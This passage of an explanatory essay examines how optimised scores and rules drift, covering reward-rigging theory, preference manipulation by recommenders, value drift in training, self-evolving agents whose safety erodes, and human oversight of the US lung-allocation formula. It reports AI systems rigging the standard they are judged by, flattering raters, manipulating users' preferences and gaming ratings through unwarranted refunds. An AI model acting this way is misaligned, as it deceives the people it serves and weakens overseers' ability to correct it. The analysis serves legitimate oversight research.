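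Another option is to use several scores, so that each one covers something the others miss. A separate score for honesty would have helped in the six-agent game, which did not measure it. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still applies to any combination that leaves something out, and someone has to set the weights. Corrections can also fail, as in the 2024 study of direct alignment, where adding a term to control the length of answers did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem when they make different mistakes, but models trained on the same labels are likely to share some mistakes.

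Finally, people can check results that the tuner never sees. Raychev and colleagues' findings suggest checking what the tuned system produces now, since its agreement with old examples is little guide to that. Developers can also collect fresh human labels during tuning and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the tuning into k such rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, under simplifying assumptions they had not tested. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so each further gain of that size needs four times as many rounds of human labelling.

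People who check a system can also be fooled. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A human check also stops being independent if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes, because the check has then become part of what the system is optimised for.

### Whether to cap optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that these remedies are not enough for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They reason that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model capacity are finite, and that the objective is itself an imperfect version of what the developers want. Under strong optimisation, these gaps can make further progress on the objective harmful. Nobody can predict where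 the harm begins, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. They conclude that developers should stop optimising while there is still a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot go further.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third goes beyond what the mathematics has established. Maier and colleagues treat the harmful version of Goodhart's law as a plausible default, but the theorems cover only particular distributions of error, and not knowing how often a score has huge errors doesn't show that such errors are common. The last step also counts against their proposal, because if nobody can tell where the harm begins, they can't know how large a safety margin to leave. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the right amount of optimisation depends on how much evidence lies behind the score, so a uniform cap would be too strict for some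 systems and too loose for others.

Some heavily tuned rules have also worked well outside the setting in which they were tuned. DiscoRL trained agents successfully in games that its developers had not used, and Koster and colleagues' redistribution rule, tuned on simulated players, won votes from real players. These are good counterexamples to the idea that rules optimised hard in simulation always fail in reality. But in both cases the final test used the same kind of measure as the tuning, game results in one and votes in the other, so neither result shows whether a tuned rule serves purposes that its score does not measure.

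The case for a cap is strongest where people could not recover from going too far. A transplant board that sees deaths rise can restore the old weights, though too late for some patients. Maier and colleagues are thinking of systems that might resist correction, where people may be unable to reverse a decline they notice afterwards. METR's trouble with Sol makes this worry more credible because it shows that skilled evaluators can lose track of what a system can do, but it gives little reason to cap the tuning of a six-weight formula.

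For rules like that formula, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests limiting the speed of tuning instead. A board could let the tuner move each weight by only a few percentage points at a time, then check outcomes outside the score, such as how far families have to travel, before allowing the next change. This would delay good changes as well as bad ones. It would also depend on the board noticing which omitted outcome had begun to matter most.

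## Whether the standard itself shifts under repeated tuning

A board that updates its score from time to time can correct omissions that would remain in a fixed one. But if the tuner's actions affect those updates, the tuner can improve its result either by doing better on the current score or by leading the board to adopt one that is easier to satisfy.

### When a system can choose its judge

Suppose a hospital's purchasing system has to find out what matters before it orders supplies. It can ask either of two managers, and it adopts the answer as the standard for scoring its orders. One manager will say "cheap", which lets the system earn 10 points, and the other will say "careful", which lets it earn only 6. A system that maximises its final score will ask the manager who says "cheap", regardless of which manager is right, and it will have followed its instructions exactly without deceiving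 anyone.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out the theory of such cases. They study systems that learn their reward function and pursue it at the same time. A learning process, in their sense, takes the full history h of what the system did and observed, and gives a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. The process is *riggable* if the system can change the average reward function it expects to end up with by acting differently. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on background facts about the world, so that asking can reveal the answer but not alter it. Formally, each possible world μ must come with its own probabilities P(R | μ), such that

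P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. What the system does then affects only its beliefs about which world it is in.

The same procedure can be safe or unsafe depending on how the managers answer. If both managers always report the same hospital policy, and that policy is equally likely to be "cheap" or "careful", the process is uninfluenceable, because the system expects 8 points whomever it asks. If the managers disagree and the system knows how each will answer, the process is riggable, because the system can choose between 10 points and 6 by choosing whom to ask.

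In an intermediate case, each manager's answer is a separate coin toss. The chance of hearing "cheap" is one half with either manager, so the system cannot shift the odds, and the process is *unriggable*. But when the two managers would disagree, the system still determines the standard by choosing whom to ask. A chess example from the same paper shows how bad the result can be. A coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black, and the system gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may change the rule so that it gets the point if its own side loses. The odds of being rewarded for a white win stay at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the system will make the change because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

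Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. This is less comforting than it sounds. In the coin-toss case, the construction in the paper gives the following standard for worlds where both managers would say "cheap":

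1.5 × cheap − 0.5 × careful.

It rewards savings and penalises care, which neither manager asked for.

Rigging can also be wasteful. Suppose that asking the manager who says "cheap" loses the system 3 points under either standard. The system still asks that manager, because 10 − 3 is more than 6. It could have asked the other manager and then bought the same cheap supplies, which would have scored 3 points more by both standards. But it would then have been scored by the "careful" standard, under which cheap supplies earn little. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a sure loss of this kind, while any riggable process can lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

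A system may also avoid learning what standard it should follow. In one simulation, an agent could ask its parents whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. Both parents would have said "doctor". The agent chose banking without asking, because until it asked, half of its score still came from banking. It scored 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

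The proposed remedy is to tie the score to something the system cannot influence. Designers could tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. Any message the system wrote itself would be no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. In the banker simulation, an agent with this kind of score became a doctor and earned 0.9 points. A hospital would find the method harder to use, because after ten years of tuning nobody can say what its managers would have wanted without the tuner.

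An uninfluenceable learning process also limits people, because they must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore resembles the locked directive in Williamson's story. Repeated rounds of voting, like those in HCMD-zero, keep the standard open to correction, but each rule also shapes the experience people draw on when they next vote.

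### When people's preferences move

The two managers had fixed opinions, but real people change their minds, partly because of the systems they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a reward function R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, so a designer has to decide which θ to use when evaluating each action.

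In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would now rate this at −100, but after one exposure he becomes a believer and rates each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by his preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him raises the recommender's score. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time follow roughly this standard, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

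Judging everything by Bob's earlier preferences prevents the conversion. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Following earlier preferences can also lead people into lives they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

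People often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a reason to judge it by their later preferences. But the system then gains by changing people so that they approve. Converting Bob helps the system even over a single step, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training chatbots, where people compare answers after reading them, so a model can do well by flattering them or hiding information from them.

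Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives, but not all. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to change Bob's preferences when it is judged by his current ones. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead takes account of the resulting loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, but this gives up the chance to help them do better than they would alone. Another uses a single correct standard, which someone has to choose. The paper places coherent extrapolated volition in this category. Their most cautious proposal lets the system act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would prefer the result to having no system. One state in which they would not prefer it is enough to block an action, and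 in Bob's case the system may do nothing.

These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, without showing how often it would. But the analysis assumes the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better surveys would not solve the problem.

### Where a model's values come from

Language models often act as judges, as in the studies where one rated stories or explanations. If developers retrain the judge, its values may change, which would change the scores it gives.

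In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues studied at which stage of training a model acquires its values. They trained four small open models in the two usual stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

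When a Llama model was fine-tuned on real chat logs, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of the training. When the same model was fine-tuned on synthetic instructions, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Developers use both data sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so they can give a model opinions without deciding to.

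Preference optimisation changed little, according to the paper, because the paired answers in popular data sets differ more in style than in values. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite sides, one method raised support on immigration by 0.53, while another, which penalises departures from the earlier model, had almost no effect. The change was not always small even with the popular data sets, since one method raised the supportive share on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 the paper reports as a distinct effect of fine-tuning. The study also followed each model through training only once, and it measured the opinions models express, which may differ from how they act.

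### Agents that keep changing themselves

*Self-evolving* agents go through many updates after release. They save notes from finished tasks, write tools for later use, or retrain themselves, usually using task success as the score. Several studies have tested whether these agents stay safe.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, built agents on seven models and let them collect notes from harmless tasks only. The models themselves stayed the same. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests in three tests, two on the web and one in a simulated household. With the notes, all seven carried out more of the requests in all three tests. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers repeated the experiment on five models with extra instructions of equal length in place of the notes. These are the percentages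 of harmful requests the agents carried out in one of the web tests:

| Model | Before | With notes | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the notes made the difference. Notes from successful errands contain many examples of acting and none of refusing. However, part of the increase in unsafe behaviour comes from greater competence. The researchers reviewed the household cases in which an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Depending on the model, between 18% and 39% of the switches happened mainly because the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output, so it could finish a task it would previously have failed. Adding notes about refusals made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless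 requests.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call unintended changes of this kind *misevolution* and report finding them in other parts of agents as well. After one coding agent drew up strategies from three rounds of software repairs, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

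In another of their experiments, an automatic search rearranged the steps of a coding system to improve its results, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement made three attempts and combined them into a final answer, which seemed harmless. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage.

When Shao and colleagues trained models on data the models had generated, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. But a customer-service agent showed no change for more than 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This agent is the most similar to the purchasing system in the earlier example, because it had learned how to get high ratings from the people judging it. The timing comes from only ten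 test queries, repeated every ten rounds, so it is weak evidence about how suddenly such changes usually happen.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if safety falls by 1% in each generation, about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) remains after fifty. Nobody measured that rate, and the experiments do not show a steady one. The calculation is still a good argument against comparing each version only with the one before it, because a monitor that tolerates a 1% fall would approve all fifty versions. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline early.

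*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-evolving assistant with a copy that could not update itself and ran both on 48 sequences of everyday tasks. The models included GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. The evolving agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but in every comparison they also committed safety failures that their unchanged copies avoided. For example, one agent applied a lesson from an earlier task too broadly and disclosed access information that its new task did not require. The researchers searched for such failures and chose tests that the unchanged agents passed, so the results show that evolution can cause these failures but do not measure how often users would encounter them.

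### Breeding and natural selection

The same survey argues that safety measures reduce performance, so selection removes them unless the score rewards safety. Selection has made many animals selfish, but it could favour obedience in AI systems, because developers choose which systems to keep and copy. Wild animals multiply if they are good at surviving and reproducing, whatever anyone else wants. Farmers, by contrast, decide which animals to breed, so a ram that attacks the farmer has fewer lambs, and such breeding has made cattle docile.

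This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish machines. It is less reassuring about drift, because breeders also get traits they did not intend. People bred some dogs for flat faces, and many of those dogs struggle to breathe. Breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so a company that chooses agents by customer ratings will end up with agents that give away refunds. As developers leave more of the choosing to automatic scores or to the agents themselves, selection becomes less like breeding. An agent that is good at getting itself copied could then spread even if no one benefits from it.

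EvolutionaryAgent, a 2024 project, was an early attempt to breed agents for norms that change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers set the initial social norms and the direction in which they should develop, but did not intervene at each step. Agents that conformed better to the norms were more likely to reproduce, so their strategies spread and gradually settled into new norms. The standard was meant to shift, in a direction people chose. But because the agents were selected for conformity, the method is only as good as that direction. If the norms moved the wrong way, an agent that kept to a better old norm would leave fewer descendants.

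Agents might also hold one another to a standard. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of agents that follow constitutions, and finds that alignment lasts better when their help to humans and their refusal to trade with other agents both depend on the current state of the population. The paper adds that such populations can discipline themselves only if production stays largely decentralised. An agent that needs no trading partners loses little when others refuse to trade with it. This kind of enforcement would also protect bad norms as firmly as good ones.

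### Telling correction from drift

Some changes to a score are improvements, because a score that never changed would preserve its authors' mistakes. Suppose an employment office tunes its rules to maximise a score, the number of people placed in work within three months. Over the years, it begins to count only jobs that last a year, because clients kept coming back after short contracts. It also stops counting people with long illnesses. Under the tuned rules, they had received so little help that few of them still came, and the staff no longer thought of them as clients.

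Judging by their own values, most people would call the change to lasting jobs a correction and the exclusion of ill people drift. The staff might defend both changes, but their approval wouldn't settle the question, because the tuner helped to decide whom they met. Asking the founders would protect the ill clients, but it would also protect the founders' prejudices. If they had excluded married women and still believed in doing so, waiting for their approval would keep that exclusion in place. Requiring founders and staff to agree, in the spirit of Carroll and colleagues' cautious proposal, has the same problem, because the founders could still block the change.

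It is easier to check whether the tuner caused a change. The agency could run a few offices without it, much as Das and colleagues kept copies that could not update themselves. If staff in those offices also come to prefer lasting jobs, the tuner probably didn't cause that preference. It probably did cause staff to forget about ill clients if that happens only in the tuned offices. This comparison can detect the tuner's influence but can't show that the influence was bad, because staff might have learned from the tuner's records how many clients were coming back.

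The agency could also check whether revisions tend to raise or lower the marks of the rule already in use. A tuner that rigs its score makes it easier, so its revisions would tend to raise those marks. If revisions were equally likely to raise or lower them, the probability of eight in a row raising them would be 1 in 256. (This test is this author's own.) A long run would not prove rigging, since people also give up targets that turn out to be impossible. In the example, counting only lasting jobs lowers the office's marks, while leaving out people who are hard to place raises them. A revision that lowers the marks is less likely to be the tuner's doing, although a system that plans far ahead might accept lower marks now for an easier score later, as the recommender did with Bob.

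Neither check can show which values are right. A further test is whether the people who lose by a change had a chance to object and got an answer. This test is not neutral, because it assumes that they deserve a hearing, but people who disagree about the goals of an employment office could still accept it. Much of what people now regard as moral progress began with complaints from those the old standard harmed. The office could easily have missed such complaints, because its ill clients had stopped coming before it changed the score, and someone would have had to seek them out.

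## Whether people who hold the final say can use it

Most plans for tuning a rule leave somebody with the final say, such as a board, voters or an official who signs each decision. That power is of little use to people who can't tell when to refuse, or who learn too late that they should have. The employment office whose ill clients had stopped coming could still correct its score, for example, but it no longer met anyone who would give it a reason to.

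### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from political debates about banning autonomous weapons. Philosophers have since spelled out two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from a theory of moral responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza, who asked when a person controls their own actions.

*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and good results so far are not enough to show that it does. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. In a hospital formula, a weight should change if the reason for it disappears. If the weights would not change in this way, the formula fails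 the tracking condition, even if its results are good.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator, and people can disagree about which reasons matter. A system can also meet the condition and still serve bad goals. To carry out an unlawful attack, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The commander would have control of the weapon in this sense and would be guilty partly for that reason. A transplant formula could likewise be under meaningful human control and still be unjust.

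*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and also realises that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Responsibility can go back to an earlier moment, since a drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident but could have chosen not to drink. The same person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Tuned rules encourage this kind of split, because analysts know how the search worked and a board signs the result.

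### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people can achieve and then turns to machines. It criticises writers who warn of losing control to AI for rarely saying what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would rise anyway. On this definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as their food supply, without any machine gaining control of it.

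Control then has four requirements: people must be able to set and reset goals, they need a working loop of noticing, deciding and acting, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. In a tuned rule, the score expresses the goal, so a board that cannot revise the score has lost some control, even if the tuner optimises the score perfectly. Holding on to a small goal can mean losing a larger one. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who refuses to change route when the road to the airport closes, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday.

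Resetting can also go wrong through value drift. For example, a research community may start out wanting good research and end up wanting as many publications as possible.

The definition is very broad. Whoever sets the goal decides what "plausible" and "reliable" mean, and Chin and colleagues accept that nobody ever has complete control, so a hospital cannot use the definition to decide how much loss of control is too much. It is most useful for making people ask who is in control and at what level. For the lung formula, the answer differs between the board, the expert committee and the patients.

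### The lung formula after the tuning

Legislators, experts and members of the community all influenced the lung formula's score before the algorithm proposed any weights. According to UNOS, the team that designed the formula first fitted a model to thousands of past matches to find out which preferences the old policy implied. It then helped the committee and the wider community revisit those value judgements. OPTN (2020), a report by the national transplant network, gives the results of an August 2020 exercise in which community members ranked the attributes by importance. The committee grouped the attributes under five broad goals, which OPTN's *Request for Feedback* links to requirements in federal transplant law.

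The committee could also see consequences, but only in a simulator that replayed the cases of patients from 2009 to 2011. To study blood groups, Papalexopoulos and colleagues generated 10,000 policies with random weights. Giving more weight to biological disadvantages helped patients in group O, but a very large weight widened the gaps between groups, so the committee kept the blood-type weight at 5%.

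In a public comment on HRSA's page about the formula, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplant rates for patients in blood group O fell unexpectedly after the policy began in March 2023. He says the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping an older priority for identical blood groups, and that a correction followed in September. If his account is right, people noticed an error and used their final say to fix it within six months, although some patients probably waited longer in the meantime.

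The next change was more contentious. In October 2025, HRSA reported a rise in allocation *out of sequence*, in which a lung goes to someone other than the candidate whose turn it is. Its preliminary analysis found that the rise correlated with the 2023 policy. None of the targets that Papalexopoulos and colleagues list for their dashboard measures whether people follow the ranking. The tuner was used to find a formula with good simulated outcomes, and nobody had made compliance by hospitals one of its goals.

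On November 13, the committee discussed the board's request for a proposal that the board could consider a week later, according to a summary of the committee's meeting (OPTN, 2025). An action plan included more points for placement efficiency as a short-term trial. On November 20, the board voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency. According to the summary of that board meeting (OPTN, 2025), the tight timetable had constrained the modelling, and allocation out of sequence was already falling towards its level before the 2023 policy.

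HRSA gives the weights before and after, as percentages of the total score:

| Part of the formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology (blood group, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access (children, past living donors) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The change is larger than it looks. Suppose one candidate earns every point for placement efficiency and another, far away, earns none. Under the old weights, the distant candidate came first with a lead of more than 10 points on the other four parts. The lead now has to exceed 15 points, and those parts pay only 85/90 of what they used to, so it would have been worth about 15.9 points before. Relative to everything else, placement efficiency counts for 59% more. (This calculation is this author's own. It leaves out a new scale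 for turning distance into points, which arrived with the new weights.)

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says that the expert committee unanimously opposed the change and that the board bypassed the usual public comment beforehand. It also wrongly describes placement efficiency as a new category, when the category already had 10% of the points. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the foundation urged people to comment by the July 3 deadline. HRSA lists the change as in effect while the proposal goes through the formal process. Opponents could normally have argued against a proposal before it took effect, but here they have to get an existing rule reversed, which is usually harder.

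The comments show how much people can do with a readable formula. Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argue that older patients with scarred lungs may depend on donors from further away and would lose under the new weights. Sinha wants the old weights back, but adds that if the 15% stays, the extra five points should come only from the priority for children, which would drop from 20 to 15. Many people would reject this, but he could state it in one sentence, and anyone can work out who would gain and lose.

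The board had control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because it set a new goal and changed the rule to pursue it. It also did not defer to the tuner, since it chose 15% although the earlier analysis had favoured 10%. But the committee, which knew most about the consequences, could not stop the change, and patients had even less power. Asking only whether humans had the final say would miss these differences in power.

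The board's trial had some merit, because it responded to a problem the optimisation had left out, and a trial with real patients can reveal effects that simulations miss, as happened with group O. But the evidence linking the formula to out-of-sequence allocation was a correlation, and the problem was already shrinking. William Simmons, a transplant recipient, reports a complaint from patient groups that the network used to model changes extensively beforehand and now catches problems afterwards. Errors in such a trial harm patients, so it would be much easier to defend if the board had said in advance how many additional deaths on the waiting list would end it. HRSA's summary of the expected effects lists shorter distances, simpler logistics and better compliance, but gives no figure for any of them.

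### Overseers who cannot do the job

The transplant board at least had time to read a proposal, but other overseers have to judge a system while it is running. Chin and colleagues imagine a person supervising an assembly process that is too complicated for them. Faced with too many options, the person does nothing, and the process runs as if nobody were supervising it. This can happen even when the overseer is conscientious, and whoever designed the job could have predicted it.

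Military commanders face a similar difficulty. Before sending out an autonomous drone, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, how closely people must supervise it and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. The general would also need to know whether staff had enough training and could switch the drone off at once. A regulation can require all this even if nobody can do it. Some writers also argue that people who rely on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the results, which would weaken the other half of the tracing condition.

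Deferring to a machine is sometimes right. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from collisions, and the default policy in a split-second emergency is to follow them. The pilot may override the system, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding their own system. But nobody can assess such a system from scratch in a few seconds, so human control rests mostly on earlier work by engineers, inspectors and the pilot. The pilot should check before the flight that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do.

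This suggests that human reviewers would be better used to check the formula than to second-guess every output. Experiments cited by Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that a human check on each decision can lower accuracy. With a formula, a committee can spend months reviewing a rule that will then decide thousands of cases. That advantage shrinks as the tuner changes the rule more often. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful changes, the chance that at least one gets through after ten have come up for approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

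How often people review a rule also matters. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who sees one entrance every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. A board that reviews a rule twice a year leaves much longer gaps. It could meet more often, but then it might have too much to review, like a company that can answer one request for information but not a thousand. Reviewers need a way to decide which changes deserve their attention, and if they use the tuner's own score, they will tend to see the changes that the score already marks as doubtful.

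### Safeguards for the rule and for the score

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuner that uses evolutionary search to revise a customer-support agent's written prompt, typically every week. The prompt is the agent's rule for what tone to take, when to use its tools and how to structure an answer, and it changes far more often than a transplant board changes a rule.

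In a two-week trial with LinkedIn's users, the share of product and technical questions that the agent resolved without passing them to a person rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. When it passed a conversation on, it chose the correct human queue 68.8% of the time, up from 38.2%. The new version also searched for information differently and came with a new system for evaluating answers, so the trial doesn't show how much the evolved prompts contributed. A separate test of the prompts used only 30 examples, and the best prompt's score rose from 20 correct answers to 22 over two generations.

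LinkedIn's main protection is to treat its business rules as hard constraints. The system removes any prompt that violates a rule, or scores it zero, before choosing which prompts to keep. This is stronger than a penalty, because a prompt that lost 5 points for breaking a rule but gained 8 by doing so would still come out ahead. A filter would reject that prompt however much it gained.

The filter is somewhat hard for a reader to verify. Wang and colleagues' printed procedure uses the business rules to write the first prompts but has no later step that removes prompts that break them, though the scoring function may do this. The timing of the check matters because combining or altering prompts can delete an instruction that every first-generation prompt contained. The check also applies to prompts rather than conversations, where an agent can disobey a correct instruction.

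Even a perfect filter only ensures that every surviving prompt meets the listed conditions. It doesn't change how the score ranks those prompts. If the score rewarded the wrong thing, the tuner would optimise for it in any way the constraints allowed. In Kumar, Saito and colleagues' six-agent game, a constraint could have kept an honesty rule in the constitution, but the score would still have favoured agents that gave up as little as possible to follow it.

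The score also needs protection. At LinkedIn, much of it comes from a language model that marks the agent's answers, and Wang and colleagues periodically check its marks against human labels. On 100 support chats, the two matched 87% of the time, close to the 92% rate at which the human reviewers agreed with one another. The match fell to 67% when the model gave a single overall mark instead of separate ones. Separate marks also let the people in charge see whether answers have become less complete or less faithful to the help articles. But because the reviewers followed set guidelines, checking against their labels can only show how well the model applies those guidelines, and can't show whether the guidelines themselves cover the right things.

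Logs and rollback can protect both. LinkedIn stores its prompts and evaluation methods as numbered versions, so staff can find out when either changed. A new prompt has to pass tests on past cases and then a gradual release, and the system can return to the previous version if something fails. However, a fault that the tests and monitoring don't measure will not trigger a rollback. Restoring an old prompt also may not restore its old behaviour, because the help articles it draws on may have been updated since it last ran. The lung formula is easier to restore because HRSA publishes the old weights beside the new ones, but restoring them cannot reverse transplants already carried out.

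Approval protects only the parts of a system that the approver sees. A board that receives a list of weights can reject bad weights, but to protect the score it would also need to approve the targets, the simulator's assumptions and any change to either. Likewise, the seven rules of the evolved constitution were easy to read, but a reader could learn little from them about the score that had produced them. Publishing the score with the rule would let outsiders criticise both. Publishing the reason for each weight, and what its authors expect it to do, would also help later committee members know which facts would justify changing it.

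### When nobody can say why

A complete log records what changed and when, but it may not show why the current rule works. Suppose a tuner makes thirty small changes to a formula over several years, and a committee approves each one because it raises the score. The seventh may have helped only because of the third, and the twentieth may have made both unnecessary. Testing the formula without each change in turn would take thirty simulations, and testing it without each pair would take another 435. There are more than a billion possible combinations (2³⁰), so no one will test them all. A new member who asks why urgency has a weight of 0.41 may learn only that it scored better than 0.40.

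Every approval in this story was reasonable, but in terms of the tracking condition, the formula is no longer connected to anybody's reasons. If a reason for an early change disappeared, the committee wouldn't know which weight to revisit. The thirty single tests would be a sensible precaution. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they removed the marks from their evaluation one at a time. Removing the mark for faithfulness to the help articles lowered the match with human labels by 11 points, while removing the mark for completeness lowered it by only 1. A board could test its old changes the same way every few years and drop any that no longer made a difference.

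The lung formula has not reached that state, because people can still state and dispute the reasons for its main weights. But Sinha describes an early version of the problem. The blood-group rules changed in March 2023, in September 2023 and again with the new weights, which cut the blood-type share from 5% to about 4.7%. Each change had its own justification, but Sinha says no published analysis has examined their combined effect on patients in group O.

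Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies and call it gradual disempowerment. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, AI could disrupt the economy, culture and the state in small steps, and incentives could lead each to drift away from what people want. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even though no machine had seized power. For example, a hospital might adopt a tuned formula because its funder compares it with hospitals that already have one. Its managers could refuse, but they would lose money by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's.

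Other writers, not responding to that paper in particular, doubt that there is much control to lose. Lee (2021) argues that people never had it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) think that outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but never command it, and they recommend watching how it works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that doing this successfully is itself a kind of control. That seems right. The people who corrected the blood-group rule did not command every detail of the transplant system, but they had enough control to make a correction that a committee with an inexplicable formula could not have made.

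A harder objection is that giving up control can be an improvement. Nyholm (2022) points out that control is not always good, since control over other people can amount to slavery. Di Nucci (2020) describes a paradox in which people gain control over larger matters by letting go of smaller ones. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. The lung committee did something like this when it stopped adjusting weights by trial and error and debated outcomes instead, and it probably got more of what it wanted. So counting the decisions people have handed to machines would be a poor way to measure disempowerment.

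A board that lets a tuner set its weights needs a way to see where its decisions are leading, such as figures on deaths and waiting times that the tuner does not produce. It also needs members who still remember what they wanted those figures to be.
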